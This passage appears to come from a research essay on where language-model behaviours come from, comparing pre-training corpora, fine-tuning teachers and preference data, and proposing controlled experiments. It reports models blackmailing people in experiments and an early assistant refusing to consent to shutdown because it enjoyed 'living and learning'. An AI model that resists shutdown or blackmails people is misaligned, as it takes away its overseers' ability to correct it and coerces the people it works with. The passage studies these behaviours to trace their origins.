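This also complicates the view of Kutasov's team that Claude's blackmail came from its pre-training corpus. In Gemini, changing the teacher was enough to prevent blackmail. Both accounts could be right if the corpus makes the behaviour possible and the SFT responses make it likely.

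Distress, by contrast, fell when the prompts changed but hardly depended on the teacher. After training on Olmo's data, the Gemini base model still showed more distress than Olmo did. This difference may come from pre-training, though the two base models also differ in many other ways.

The experiment also helps explain why filtering fails. In 734 of the 10,000 examples, one of the responses mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to cause date confusion, while using Olmo's for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest prevented it. Deleting the 734 prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail showed the same pattern with 540 examples that involved role-play.

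One possible reason is that the remaining responses contain milder forms of the trait, and another is that they all suggest the same kind of assistant. The team couldn't tell which. Either way, if many different parts of the data can each produce a behaviour, removing any one of them changes little. Influence functions have the same limitation, because they estimate the effect of adding or removing a small amount of text.

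### An assistant that objects to being shut down

Grosse's team studied a response from an early Anthropic assistant. A user had told it that the experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant refused and wrote that it enjoyed "living and learning".

For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages had little to do with shutdown. One was about an Israeli coalition government with "no right to continue existing". In the top passage for the 52-billion-parameter model, a lonely HAL 9000 pleads with the crew to stay. The next passage described a man close to death in a desert. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the assistant was imitating such writing at an abstract level. This is plausible, but they examined base models smaller than the one behind the assistant, and several other explanations are still possible.

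| Possible source | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stories about AI | Corpora with and without the stories, then the same SFT | Objections are rarer without the stories |
| Human writing about survival | Base models from the same two corpora | The model without AI stories still objects |
| Transcripts of earlier chatbots on the web | Corpora with and without the transcripts, then the same SFT | Objections are rarer without the transcripts |
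| SFT responses | One base model and set of prompts, with different teachers | Objections follow the teacher |
| Preference data | One model before and after DPO, then DPO with the suspect pairs swapped | Objections appear with DPO and disappear after the swap |
| The user's question | Neutral and leading questions | Objections follow only leading questions |

Changing the question and the teacher takes few resources, so those tests should come first. But testing one source at a time could miss an effect that depends on both the corpus and the teacher, so a better experiment would vary both. Researchers would pre-train one model on ordinary text and another with unrelated stories in place of those about AI. They would then fine-tune one copy of each model on responses from a teacher that objects to shutdown, and another copy on responses from a teacher that doesn't. Each of the four combinations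 would need several runs to show how much the results vary by chance.

If the teacher alone is responsible, both models that learned from the objecting teacher will object equally often, whatever their corpus. If the stories are responsible, both models trained on them will object more, whatever their teacher. If objections are common only when a model has both the stories and the objecting teacher, changing either one would be enough to prevent them.
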